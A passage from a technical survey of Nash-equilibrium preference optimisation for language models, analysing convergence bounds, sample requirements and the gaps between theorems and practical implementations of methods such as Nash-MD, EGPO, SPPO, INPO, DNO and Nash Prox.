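where $c_t$ does not depend on $\pi$. Setting $\pi = \tilde\pi_t$ makes the left side zero and gives $c_t \le -\eta_t\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi_t\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. For the multiplicative step, Munos and colleagues use a general lemma on mirror descent, which yields

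$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_{t+1}) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\tilde\pi_t) + \eta_t\Big[\tfrac12 - P(\pi^*_\beta\succ\tilde\pi_t)\Big] + 2\eta_t^2.$$

Combining the two statements, the win rate and the two penalties for leaving the reference policy add up to the payoff $V_\beta$ of the regularised game:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta_t\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_t) + \eta_t\Big[\tfrac12 - V_\beta(\pi^*_\beta,\tilde\pi_t)\Big] + 2\eta_t^2.$$

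The equilibrium policy scores at least one half against every opponent in the regularised game, so the bracket is never positive and can be dropped. If the opponent were $\pi_t$, the win rate would refer to one policy and the penalty to another, and they would not combine in this way. What remains is the recursion

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta_t\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_t) + 2\eta_t^2.$$

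Each round shrinks the divergence by a fraction $\eta_t\beta$ and adds an error of $2\eta_t^2$. The step size has to fall over time so that the errors die out, but slowly enough that the shrinking continues. Munos and colleagues choose $\eta_t = 2/(\beta(t+2))$. In round 0 this makes $\eta_t\beta = 1$, which removes all dependence on the initial policy and leaves a divergence of at most $2/\beta^2$. Now suppose that the divergence after $t$ rounds is at most $8/(\beta^2(t+1))$. The recursion bounds the next one by

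$$\Big(1-\frac{2}{t+2}\Big)\frac{8}{\beta^2(t+1)} + \frac{8}{\beta^2(t+2)^2} \le \Big(1-\frac{1}{t+2}\Big)\frac{8}{\beta^2(t+1)} = \frac{8}{\beta^2(t+2)},$$

which completes the induction. The theorem is therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)}.$$

Reaching a KL divergence of at most 0.1 between the policy and the equilibrium policy takes about 8,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 800,000 at β = 0.01. The two policies' win rates can still differ by up to 0.22 at that divergence, by Pinsker's inequality, which converts a KL divergence into a bound on differences in probability. Lowering the bound on the win-rate difference to 0.01 takes about 4 million rounds at β = 0.1.

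The constant 8 can be improved. Using Hoeffding's lemma in the multiplicative step replaces $2\eta_t^2$ with $\eta_t^2/8$ and makes the final bound 16 times smaller. The 8,000 rounds become 500 and the 800,000 become 50,000, but the factor $1/\beta^2$ remains.

The theorem's bound is also uninformative until training has run for many rounds. The equilibrium policy at least breaks even against the reference policy in the regularised game, and no win rate exceeds one, so $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is at most $1/(2\beta)$. The reference policy therefore meets this limit before any preference training. The theorem improves on it only after about $16/\beta$ rounds, or about $1/\beta$ with the better constant. For β = 0.0025, the largest value in Nan and colleagues' experiments, that means 6,400 or 400 rounds, while real runs last only a few.

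With a constant step size, the recursion shrinks the divergence geometrically towards a floor of $2\eta/\beta$. Chen and colleagues describe Nash-MD's convergence as linear (the optimisation term for geometric shrinking), but this is true only of the approach to that floor.

Later theorems show that the last iterate can converge without the special opponent. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues prove that the ordinary regularised update, with $\pi_t$ as opponent and a constant step size of at most $\beta/(\beta^2+0.5)$, satisfies

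$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_{T+1}) \le \Big(1-\frac{\eta\beta}{2}\Big)^{T}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

when it starts from the reference policy. The penalty pulls the policy inwards, and if the step is small enough the pull outweighs the outward drift. In the three-response example with a uniform reference policy and η = 1, any β above about 0.007 is enough near the equilibrium.

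The rate is geometric, but the permitted step size is proportional to β, so each round removes only about a fraction $\beta^2$ of the divergence. Starting from the worst case of $1/(2\beta)$, reaching a divergence of 0.1 takes about 400 rounds at β = 0.1 and 62,000 at β = 0.01. These counts are similar to those for Nash-MD with the better constant. The method is faster at high accuracy. At β = 0.1, it reaches a divergence of 0.001 in about 860 rounds, compared with 50,000 for Nash-MD.

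The version of Nash-MD that runs on language models departs from the theorem by replacing the exact update with policy-gradient steps and treating the mixture weight as a free parameter, where the theorem ties it to $\eta_t\beta$. In a summarisation experiment judged by PaLM 2 Large, Nash-MD worked best with a weight of 0.125 on the reference policy, and beat plain self-play 59% of the time. A policy trained only against the fixed reference policy beat that reference 94% of the time but lost to plain self-play 79% of the time. Munos and colleagues did not tune the methods separately and warn against reading the results as a ranking.

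### The bias of the regularised equilibrium

All of these last-iterate results concern the regularised game. In the earlier example with a reference policy of 80% A, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the equilibrium's exploitability in the original game from about 0.10 to about 0.008. With a uniform reference policy over $N$ responses, the regularised equilibrium's exploitability is at most $\beta\ln N$.

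The obvious remedy is to reduce β, but cutting it by a factor of ten multiplies the number of rounds in the bounds above by about a hundred. Several algorithms try to avoid this trade-off.

### Moving the reference policy

One way to remove the bias is to solve the regularised game, make its equilibrium the new reference policy, and repeat. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) and COMAL (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues) both do this. The bias comes from the pull towards a fixed reference policy, and moving the reference to wherever the policy has settled removes that pull.

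The proof rests on a convenient property of the regularised game. Putting the equilibrium condition into the payoff shows that any policy $\pi$ scores exactly $\tfrac12 - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*_\beta)$ against the regularised equilibrium. Let $\pi^{n}$ be the reference policy at stage $n$, let $\pi^{n+1}$ be the resulting equilibrium, and let $\pi^*$ be an equilibrium of the original game. Since $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against $\pi^{n+1}$, computing its score in both ways gives

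$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi^{n+1}) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi^{n}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^{n+1}\|\pi^{n}).$$

Each stage brings the policy closer to $\pi^*$ by at least the distance it moves. This holds for any β, so β need not become small. The moves must shrink to zero because their sum cannot exceed the initial divergence between the policy and $\pi^*$. When the policy stops moving, all the responses it uses have the same win rate.

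In the three-response example, starting from 80% A with β = 0.1, the first three stages go as follows.

| Stage | A | B | C | Divergence from equilibrium | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.51 | 0.140 |
| 1 | 58% | 8% | 34% | 0.30 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 31% | 15% | 55% | 0.14 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 21% | 28% | 51% | 0.07 | 0.059 |

The divergence about halves at each later stage. Exploitability rises a little at stage 3, so someone who watched only exploitability might conclude that training had stopped working. Each stage also needs its own inner loop, which takes a few hundred rounds at this β by the bound above.

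Both papers prove convergence as the number of stages goes to infinity, but neither proves a rate for the whole procedure. Chen and colleagues nevertheless credit MPO with reaching a duality gap of δ in about $1/\delta^2$ steps, while a comparison in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) lists only eventual convergence. The second description matches Wang and colleagues' own theorems.

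The COMAL theorem also assumes that every regularised game is solved exactly and that the original game has an equilibrium giving nonzero probability to every response the initial model can produce. Exact solutions are unattainable in practice because nobody can tell when a language model has reached a regularised equilibrium. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the reference policy after a fixed number of updates, and they report that their analysis extends to approximate solutions.

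There is modest evidence that moving the reference policy helps on language models. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and changed its reference policy when progress stalled. Its best checkpoint beat the best checkpoint from a run with a fixed reference policy and the same initial settings 51.3% of the time, as judged by the same preference model that had supplied the training signal. Wang and colleagues also found that a fixed reference policy did worse in their safety experiment.

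### Anticipating the opponent

Another remedy, the extragradient step, addresses the cause of the circling. Plain self-play updates the policy against its current opponent, but the opponent changes along with the policy. An extragradient algorithm first takes a trial step and measures win rates against the trial policy. It then returns to where it started and takes the real step using those win rates.

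At the 50-25-25 starting point with η = 1, the trial step is the plain update described earlier. Against the trial policy, A wins 49.5% of the time, B 45.3% and C 55.2%. The real step then moves the policy to about 49.8% A, 23.9% B and 26.4% C. The divergence from the equilibrium falls slightly, from 0.0566 to 0.0560, whereas the plain step raised it to 0.0573, so the policy now spirals inwards.

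An optimistic step achieves much the same effect without a second measurement, by using the previous round's win rates to forecast the current ones. ONPO, the algorithm in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, uses this step. It has no penalty for leaving the reference policy, so it targets the original game. The paper proves that the duality gap of the average iterate shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, compared with $1/\sqrt T$ for plain self-play. The rate is faster because win rates change only as fast as the policy does, which keeps the forecast errors small enough for other terms in the analysis to cancel them.

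The stated bound on the duality gap, $4\sqrt D/T$ with a step size of at most ½, cannot be right when $D$ is large. Suppose one response beats every other with certainty, the others tie with each other, and the initial policy gives the winner a probability of $e^{-300}$. Each round multiplies the winner's odds by $e^{1/4}$, so after 600 rounds its probability is only about $e^{-150}$. The duality gap of the average policy is then almost exactly 1, but the formula gives 0.12. The standard analysis of optimistic steps gives an exploitability of roughly $2D/T$, which has the same $1/T$ rate but depends much more heavily on the initial policy. With $D = 300$, reaching an exploitability of 0.01 takes about 60,000 rounds, still far fewer than the 1.5 million for plain self-play.

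The theorem also covers only the average policy, whereas the implementation returns the last one. According to the paper, the last policy may not converge without the KL penalty.

EGPO combines extragradient steps with the KL penalty. Zhou and colleagues prove that with exact win rates its last iterate satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_T) \le (1-\eta\beta)^T\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_0), \qquad \eta \le \frac{1}{\beta+2N+1},$$

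where $N$ is the number of possible responses. The step size no longer has to shrink with β, so the number of rounds grows like $1/\beta$ instead of $1/\beta^2$. But it does have to shrink as the number of responses grows. With 1,000 responses and β = 0.1, reducing the divergence from 5 to 0.1 takes about 78,000 rounds by this bound, compared with 400 for the ordinary regularised update. EGPO has the better bound only when β is below about $1/(2N)$, or 0.0005 in this case. The dependence on $N$ may be an artefact of the proof, since the bound for the ordinary update has none.

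EGPO's better dependence on β lets it approach the original game directly. With a uniform reference policy and β set to $\varepsilon/(4\ln N)$, Zhou and colleagues prove that the last iterate reaches a duality gap of ε after about $1/(\eta\varepsilon)$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Their comparison of algorithms lists this as $1/\varepsilon$, omitting the factor $1/\eta$, which is at least $2N$. A uniform reference policy over all possible strings would also be an odd choice for a language model, because nearly all the strings sampled from it would be gibberish.

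Their theorem is most useful for real training because it allows errors in the win rates. If the errors average to zero, are independent across responses and have a variance parameter σ², the expected divergence still shrinks at the same rate, down to a floor of $4\sigma^2\ln(3N)/\beta$. Zhou and colleagues found no comparable analysis of noise for the earlier algorithms. For a small table, the floor can be converted into a number of comparisons, since estimating each win rate from $m$ comparisons makes σ² equal to $1/(4m)$. In the example with a reference policy of 80% A and β = 0.1, 440 comparisons per win rate put the floor at 0.05, and 102 rounds reduce the remaining error to 0.05. With three responses and two measurements per round, the total is about 270,000 comparisons for an expected divergence of 0.1.

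Estimating the table first and then solving it takes fewer comparisons. With the 72,000 comparisons computed earlier, the regularised exploitability is at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. By the property used for the moving reference policy, the divergence, measured in the other direction, is then at most 0.01/β = 0.1. Self-play has an advantage only when the table is too large to write down, but in that case the theorem's assumption of a separate, independent estimate for every possible response fails.

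EGPO also has a practical advantage. Many methods define each new policy as the minimiser of a loss, but engineers only approximate the minimum with a few gradient steps, and the theorems ignore the resulting error. Zhou and colleagues show that one EGPO update equals two gradient steps on a particular loss, provided that the response pairs are sampled uniformly from all possible responses. For language models, they approximate uniform sampling by sampling at high temperature from the ten most likely tokens. In their experiment with a 2-billion-parameter model, EGPO beat the reference policy about 77% of the time, compared with about 73% for Nash-MD, and beat MPO in 51% to 53% of comparisons.

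### No regularisation at all

Optimistic multiplicative weights applies the optimistic update to the original game, without any penalty. ONPO uses essentially the same step, but Chen and colleagues analyse the last iterate. They prove that after a burn-in phase the divergence from an equilibrium shrinks geometrically, so reaching a duality gap of δ takes a number of further rounds proportional to $\log(1/\delta)$. No other theorem here combines the original game, the last iterate and a geometric rate.

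The theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability, which Chen and colleagues call a natural assumption. It is hard to see how this could hold for language models. At such an equilibrium, every response wins exactly half the time against the equilibrium policy, so the condition fails if one string of gibberish loses to all sensible answers, or if one answer beats everything else. The COMAL theorem has the same weakness. When the condition fails, the theorem does not apply, but the algorithm may still converge. A single best response, for example, is an easy case even for plain self-play.

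During the burn-in phase, the policy may cycle, or it may give some responses almost no probability and come close to an equilibrium of the smaller game without them. If one of those responses would beat the current policy, its probability then has to grow back by a roughly constant factor per round. Most of the proof concerns how long this can take.

The length of the burn-in and the later rate both depend on the game, through constants such as $p$, the smallest probability that the equilibrium gives to any response, and $C$, which measures how much the win rates change when the policy is away from equilibrium. The geometric rate is of order $\eta^2p^3C^2$ per round. In the three-response example, $p = 1/3$ and $C = 0.15$, so with $\eta = 1$ this is about 0.0008, up to an unspecified constant. The actual rate near the equilibrium is about 0.013.

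An earlier analysis by Wei and colleagues (2020) had constants that grow exponentially in $1/p$, including a factor of about 10⁴⁰ with ten equally likely responses. Chen and colleagues greatly improve on this by replacing the exponential dependence with powers of $1/p$, but their burn-in bound still contains the factor $N^2/p^6$. With 1,000 responses, $p$ is at most 0.001, so that factor is at least 10²⁴. They say they did not try to make either bound tight. Some dependence on the game seems unavoidable, since Cai and colleagues (2024) showed that the last iterate of this algorithm can converge arbitrarily slowly in zero-sum games with only two actions per player.

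Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on random games with 10 responses and, using neural-network policies, with 100. They lacked the resources to test it on a language model. The tests show how much convergence depends on exact updates. SPPO, MPO and ONPO each require solving an inner problem in every round, and with ten gradient steps per inner problem, none of them converged, even after an extensive search over settings.

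The table lists the theorems. Rates describe the error after $T$ rounds unless otherwise noted. "Exact updates" means that the model can represent each new policy and that training finds it.

| Method | Target game | Iterate | Rate in rounds | Assumed exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play (SPO) | Original | Average | Exploitability of order $1/\sqrt T$ | Win rates and updates |
| Nash-MD | Regularised | Last | KL at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$ | Win rates and updates |
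| Ordinary regularised update | Regularised | Last | KL shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\beta/2$ per round, with η proportional to β | Win rates and updates |
| MPO | Original | Last | Convergence in the limit only | Win rates and updates |
| COMAL | Original | Last | Convergence in the limit only | Solution of every regularised game; also needs a full-support equilibrium |
| ONPO | Original | Average | Exploitability of order $1/T$ | Win rates and updates |
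| EGPO | Regularised | Last | KL shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\beta$ per round, with η at most about $1/(2N)$ | Updates; unbiased errors in the win rates add a floor |
| EGPO with small β | Original | Last | About $1/(\eta\varepsilon)$ rounds for a duality gap of ε | Win rates and updates; also needs a uniform reference policy |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Original | Last | Geometric after a burn-in, with constants that depend on the game | Win rates and updates; also needs a full-support equilibrium |

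## When each update is fitted to sampled comparisons

Nobody can carry out these exact updates on a language model. The multiplicative update needs the win rate of every possible response against the current policy, and a constant that makes the new probabilities sum to one over all responses. Engineers instead fit the next policy to comparisons of sampled responses. The code usually differs from the algorithm the theorems analyze at this step, within a single round.

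### SPPO: estimating the win rates

SPPO, the method of Wu and colleagues, starts from the plain self-play update. In logarithms, the exact new policy satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = \eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t) - \log Z_t$$

for every response $y$, where $Z_t$ is the normalising constant. Wu and colleagues turn this equation into a regression. They choose the policy that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t) + \log Z_t\right)^2\right],$$

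which the exact update brings to zero. Their convergence theorem, with its $1/\sqrt T$ rate for the average policy, assumes that every round finds this minimiser, using the true win rates and the true $Z_t$.

The algorithm they run has neither. Its win rates are the PairRM averages described earlier, taken over five sampled responses per prompt. If a rater had instead given five yes-or-no votes on a response with a true win rate of 0.5, the standard error of the estimated win rate would be $\sqrt{0.25/5}$, or 0.22. With five such votes each, two responses with true win rates of 0.6 and 0.4 would be ranked in the wrong order 17% of the time and tied another 20%. PairRM's averages are less noisy because it returns a probability instead of a vote, so the only randomness comes from which opponents are sampled. One of the five opponents is the response itself, which always scores one half. In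 the three-response example with a uniform policy, the standard error of SPPO's estimate is about 0.065.

Noise of this kind need not do much harm, because a least-squares fit estimates the average of its targets, and errors that average to zero cancel out given enough data. Comparing each response with itself moves every estimate a fifth of the way towards one half, which has the same effect as reducing the step size by a fifth. But Wu and colleagues keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring of the five responses, to match earlier methods that train on pairs. This selection favours responses that happened to meet weak or strong opponents, so the remaining estimates are too extreme on average.

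After three rounds, SPPO's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 28.3% when training win rates were estimated from just the two selected responses, and 28.5% when they were estimated from five. This suggests that noise in the estimates is not what limits SPPO, although a benchmark with one fixed opponent cannot measure exploitability.

The normalising constant is a bigger problem. Wu and colleagues replace $\log Z_t$ with $\eta/2$. The bounds in the previous section show that this is accurate for small η. For the policy that gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the true value at η = 1 is 0.502, compared with the approximation's 0.5. But their experiments use η = 1,000. They acknowledge that with η this large, $\log Z_t$ would be close to η, twice their constant, if the preferences ranked all responses strictly.

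In the three-response example at η = 1,000, $\log Z_t$ is about 638 and the approximation is 500. The target increase in the log-probability of C is then 140, but a response that starts at 10% can gain at most $\ln 10$, or 2.3. The minimiser produces C about 89% of the time and A about 11%, whereas the exact update produces C essentially always.

The exact update would not be desirable at this step size either. Over three rounds, it would move the policy to "always C", leave it there for a round, and then move it to "always B". Both are more exploitable than the starting policy (0.2 against 0.14). The no-regret bound is also vacuous at this step size, because its $\eta/8$ term is 125 and the quantity it bounds never exceeds 0.5. Real SPPO runs presumably stay stable because they stop well short of the minimum, after one pass over about 20,000 prompts at a small learning rate. The learning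 rate and the number of gradient steps then determine how far the policy moves, and neither appears in the theorem.

### INPO: replacing the win rates with votes

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid estimating either quantity. Their method, INPO, targets the regularised game. For two responses $y$ and $y'$, define

$$h_t(\pi;y,y') = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} - \eta\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')} - (1-\eta\beta)\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_t(y')}.$$

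The normalising constant cancels in each ratio, and the exact regularised update is the policy for which $h_t$ equals $\eta\,[P(y\succ\pi_t)-P(y'\succ\pi_t)]$ on every pair. The win rates are still there, so INPO swaps them for a constant. It samples two responses from the current policy, asks the rater which is better, labels them winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, and minimises the average of

$$\left(h_t(\pi;y_w,y_l)-\frac{\eta}{2}\right)^2.$$

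A constant can replace the win rates because the two losses differ only by an amount that does not depend on $\pi$. When both squares are expanded, the $h_t^2$ terms match, since swapping the responses only changes the sign of $h_t$. The only other term that depends on $\pi$ is the product of $h_t$ and the target. In INPO's loss, this term depends on how often each response wins its comparison. The opponent is a random draw from $\pi_t$, so the response $y$ wins with probability $P(y\succ\pi_t)$, and the product terms in the two losses agree when averaged over all pairs. Zhang and colleagues prove this and show that the exact update is the unique minimiser. The proof needs both responses to come from the current policy, so it would not apply if they were the best and worst of a larger batch.

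It also needs unlimited data. In a real run, a long response almost never appears twice, so the dataset holds one vote on each pair. A model flexible enough to fit every pair would raise each winner's log-odds over its loser by $\eta/2$, even if the true win rate were close to 50%. In the three-response example without the penalty, the exact update from 80% A raises the log-odds of C over A by 0.14η. A single vote moves them by 0.5η, and in the wrong direction 30% of the time. Votes average out only if the network generalises across similar responses and prompts, and Zhang and colleagues prove nothing about how well it does so. Their theorems give convergence rates of the same order as those for plain self-play and Nash-MD, but they assume exact win rates and do not include the number of comparisons $n$.

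In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, INPO reached 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and SPPO reached 32.8% from the same initial model. They suggest that avoiding errors in the win rates may help INPO. The SPPO ablation gives some reason to doubt this, and INPO also differs from SPPO in penalising drift from the reference policy. Like SPPO, INPO learns only from responses that the current policy produces, so it can miss a better response that the policy rarely gives.

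### DNO: a bound for one round

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, do prove a finite-sample result for the fit. Their method, DNO, also works with pairs, but uses a logistic loss to match the change in log-odds to the difference in win rates. Let $\pi^{\star}_{t+1}$ be the exact update and $\pi_{t+1}$ the fitted policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{TV}(\pi_{t+1},\pi^{\star}_{t+1})^2\right] \le O\!\left(\frac{C_t\,R_{\max}^2\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}\right).$$

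Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of responses. $N$ is the number of response pairs in the fit, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, $C_t$ measures coverage, and $R_{\max}$ comes from a boundedness assumption. The theorem also assumes that the exact update is among the candidates.

The algorithm in the theorem computes the exact win rate of every response before it fits anything, so $N$ does not count comparisons by a rater. The bound covers the error from seeing a limited number of response pairs, but not noise in the judgements.

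An exact update always improves on its predecessor. It maximises a penalised win rate on which staying at $\pi_t$ would score one half, so the new policy must win at least half the time. Rosset and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently accurate fit should also improve in every round. The accuracy needed depends on the exact update's margin over the old policy, and the bound gives the number of pairs needed to reach it. In the first round of the three-response example, with η = 1, the exact update beats the old policy 50.4% of the time, and a total variation error of 0.014 can cancel that margin. With a million candidate policies, 95% confidence, and $C_t$, $R_{\max}$ and the unstated constant all set to one, the theorem requires about 86,000 pairs to rule this out.

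The practical version of DNO departs further from the theorem. It estimates win rates from samples, using GPT-4 as the judge, and adds GPT-4's own responses to the training data. It then applies the ordinary DPO loss, which treats the winner of each pair as certain to win. The theoretical loss never has such a target, because win rates lie between 0 and 1 and the logistic function of their difference is therefore at most 0.73. Rosset and colleagues reduce this mismatch by training only on pairs with a large margin. They report that a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 7% to 33%, but Wu and colleagues describe the procedure as essentially iterative DPO.

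Rosset and colleagues do not prove a guarantee for the whole run. If every update were exact, the average policy would converge as in SPO, and they expect the errors from individual rounds to add to the bound in that guarantee.

### How errors build up over rounds

The no-regret argument from the previous section shows what such a result would need. Let $\epsilon_t(y)$ be the amount by which the fitted log-probability of $y$ falls short of the exact one in round $t$. The shortfall raises the divergence of any fixed opponent $\pi$ from the policy by the average of $\epsilon_t$ over that opponent's responses. Carrying this through the sum over rounds gives

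$$\text{exploitability}(\bar\pi) \le \frac{D}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{8} + \frac{\epsilon}{\eta},$$

where ε is the shortfall averaged over rounds and over the responses of the worst opponent.

So errors add up without compounding, which supports the expectation of Rosset and colleagues. But the last term does not shrink as $T$ grows, and it increases as the step size falls, because each round's signal is then smaller relative to the error. Even with unlimited rounds and the best step size, $\sqrt{8\epsilon}$, the bound cannot go below $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$. For the bound to guarantee an exploitability of 0.01, the average shortfall in log-probability must be at most 0.0002.

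The sign of the errors matters as well as their size. Errors that average to zero for a given opponent largely cancel over many rounds, but errors add up if the fit undervalues the same response every time.

The one-round theorem for DNO does not bound this shortfall. Suppose the exact update gives a good response a probability of 0.001 and the fitted policy gives it $10^{-9}$. The total variation distance can be as small as 0.001, yet the shortfall for an opponent who always gives that response is 13.8. A guarantee for the whole run would therefore need either a stronger result for each round or a different argument for combining the per-round results.

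In the regularised game, the pull towards the reference policy shrinks old errors. In the theorem for the ordinary regularised update, the bound on the divergence from equilibrium shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\beta/2$ each round. If the fit adds an error of $e$ per round, the accumulated error levels off at no more than $2e/(\eta\beta)$. With the largest step size the theorem allows, that is about 100 times $e$ at β = 0.1 and 10,000 times $e$ at β = 0.01. By this bound, three rounds at β = 0.1 remove only 3% of the initial divergence, so the errors in a short run add up.

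### Nash Prox: following the gradient steps

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* analyses the gradient steps, so its theorems do not assume that each round finds an exact minimiser. To update the policy's parameters, the algorithm samples prompts and pairs of responses from the current policy, gets one vote per pair, and takes a gradient step in the regularised game. The paper shows that, up to scaling and clipping, these steps match those of Online IPO, an existing method that fits log-odds to votes by least squares.

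The guarantee covers the last iterate and holds with high probability, but it rests on strong assumptions. The policy and objective must change smoothly with the parameters. The gradient noise must be controlled, which the algorithm does by clipping large values. The strongest assumption is a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least $2m$ times the exploitability, up to an error $\varepsilon_{\text{PL}}$. Without such a condition, training could stall at a policy that is still easy to beat.

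Under these assumptions, the paper gives the following orders, up to constants and logarithmic factors, for reaching a regularised exploitability of about $\varepsilon + \varepsilon_{\text{PL}}$.

| Setting | Updates | Comparisons | Comparisons at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one parameter per response | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 10⁴ |
| Many prompts, parameters shared between them | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | 10⁸ |

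The number of comparisons exceeds the number of updates because the batch size has to grow in proportion to the number of updates so far. Exploitability depends on the best reply to the current policy, which changes whenever the policy does, whereas the objective in ordinary training stays fixed. Noise in a gradient step therefore shifts the target too, and larger batches limit that shift.

The moving target also causes the instability that the paper identifies in plain self-play. Its theorem requires $\beta m \ge G^2$, where $G$ limits how fast the policy changes with its parameters. With a weak penalty, the best reply changes sharply as the policy changes. In the three-response example with a uniform reference policy, the best reply to a policy of 50% A, 25% B and 25% C gives C 35% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 0.01. At β = 0.01, a modest change in the policy can switch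 the best reply to A or B.

It is an open question whether the condition is necessary. The paper notes that earlier work on a similar algorithm needed no such condition when the updates acted directly on the probabilities. Its main evidence that the condition is necessary is that exploitability rose and fell during training for all the rival methods in a synthetic game. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because in the moving-reference example of the previous section, exploitability also rose at one stage while the policy was getting steadily closer to the equilibrium.

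The paper's remedy adds a second penalty, of weight β′, for leaving the policy at which the current stage of training began. The total penalty within a stage is then β + β′, which can be large enough for stability even when β is small. At the end of each stage the second anchor moves to the new policy. MPO and COMAL also move an anchor, but this method keeps the original reference policy as well, so it approaches the regularised equilibrium. After $k$ stages,

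$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_k) \le \left(1+\frac{\beta}{2\beta'}\right)^{-k}\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_0) + \frac{2\,\varepsilon_{\text{PP}}}{\beta^2},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{PP}}$ measures how inexactly the gradient steps solve each stage. Errors from successive stages do not pile up without limit, but the last term multiplies them by 200 at β = 0.1 and by 20,000 at β = 0.01. With β′ = 10β, the setting in the synthetic game, reducing the initial divergence tenfold takes about 47 stages. The overall numbers of updates and comparisons have the same orders as in the table, now without a lower limit on β.

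This theorem is the most complete of the group because it covers noisy votes, gradient steps and the last policy together, but it does not cover the language-model experiments. For policies with shared parameters, the paper verifies its assumptions when the Fisher information matrix is non-degenerate, which in its usual form means that every small change to the parameters changes the policy. The experiments train low-rank adapters, which change each weight matrix by the product of two smaller matrices. Doubling one of these matrices and halving the other leaves the policy unchanged, so the condition fails.

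The algorithm in those experiments, Nash Prox, also replaces the separate stages with an exponential moving average of past parameters. On a 4-billion-parameter model, it beat Online IPO in 56% of comparisons, according to a larger judge that had not supplied the training signal. The two methods differ mainly in the second anchor, so this is fairly direct evidence that the anchor helps. The paper does not compare Nash Prox with Nash-MD or EGPO on a language model, because the existing implementations of those two methods would have taken on the order of 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

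### What sampling makes unavoidable

Some of this error would remain under any algorithm. Suppose there are two responses, and A beats B with probability either ½ + ε or ½ − ε. If a policy answers A with probability $a$, its exploitability is $\varepsilon(1-a)$ in the first game and $\varepsilon a$ in the second, so the two sum to ε. When ε is around $1/(4\sqrt n)$, $n$ comparisons are often not enough to tell the games apart, so no method can do well in both. Pinsker's inequality then gives an expected exploitability of at least about $1/(16\sqrt n)$ in at least one of the games.

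The constant in this bound is weak, since the bound requires only about 40 comparisons for an exploitability of 0.01. The rate is more informative. In the original game, no theorem that covers all preferences can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, for either the last iterate or the average. The same limit holds under bandit feedback, where each player sees only the outcomes of responses it gave, because the players have less information.

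The regularised game is easier because exploitability there scales with the square of the estimation error. For a small table, estimating the preferences and then solving the game takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons, while the gradient method above takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$. The two-response argument does not explain that difference. It applies equally to every kind of output, so it leaves open whether requiring a good last iterate takes more comparisons.

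### Self-play without a rater

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, track sampling error through a whole run of self-rewarding training, a different kind of self-play in which the model judges its own responses. In their version, the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current policy. Each round draws $n$ pairs of responses from that policy and fits the next policy to the differences in reward.

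Let $y_T^*$ be the most likely response of the final policy. For a chosen shortfall $s$, they bound the share of prompts on which the final policy gives this response a probability of at most $1-s$:

$$\Pr_x\!\left[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x)\le 1-s\right] \lesssim \frac{1}{\gamma s}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\;r^{\,T-1}\right), \qquad r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}.$$

The initial model affects the guarantee through $\kappa_0$, the average over prompts of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability that the initial model gives to its most likely response. The number $c$ is the lowest probability that any round's policy gives to its most likely response on any prompt, and $\gamma$ measures how much more likely that response is than the second most likely one. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $c = 0.01$, each extra round divides the term containing $\kappa_0$ by about 3.3. Eventually only an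 error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ remains.

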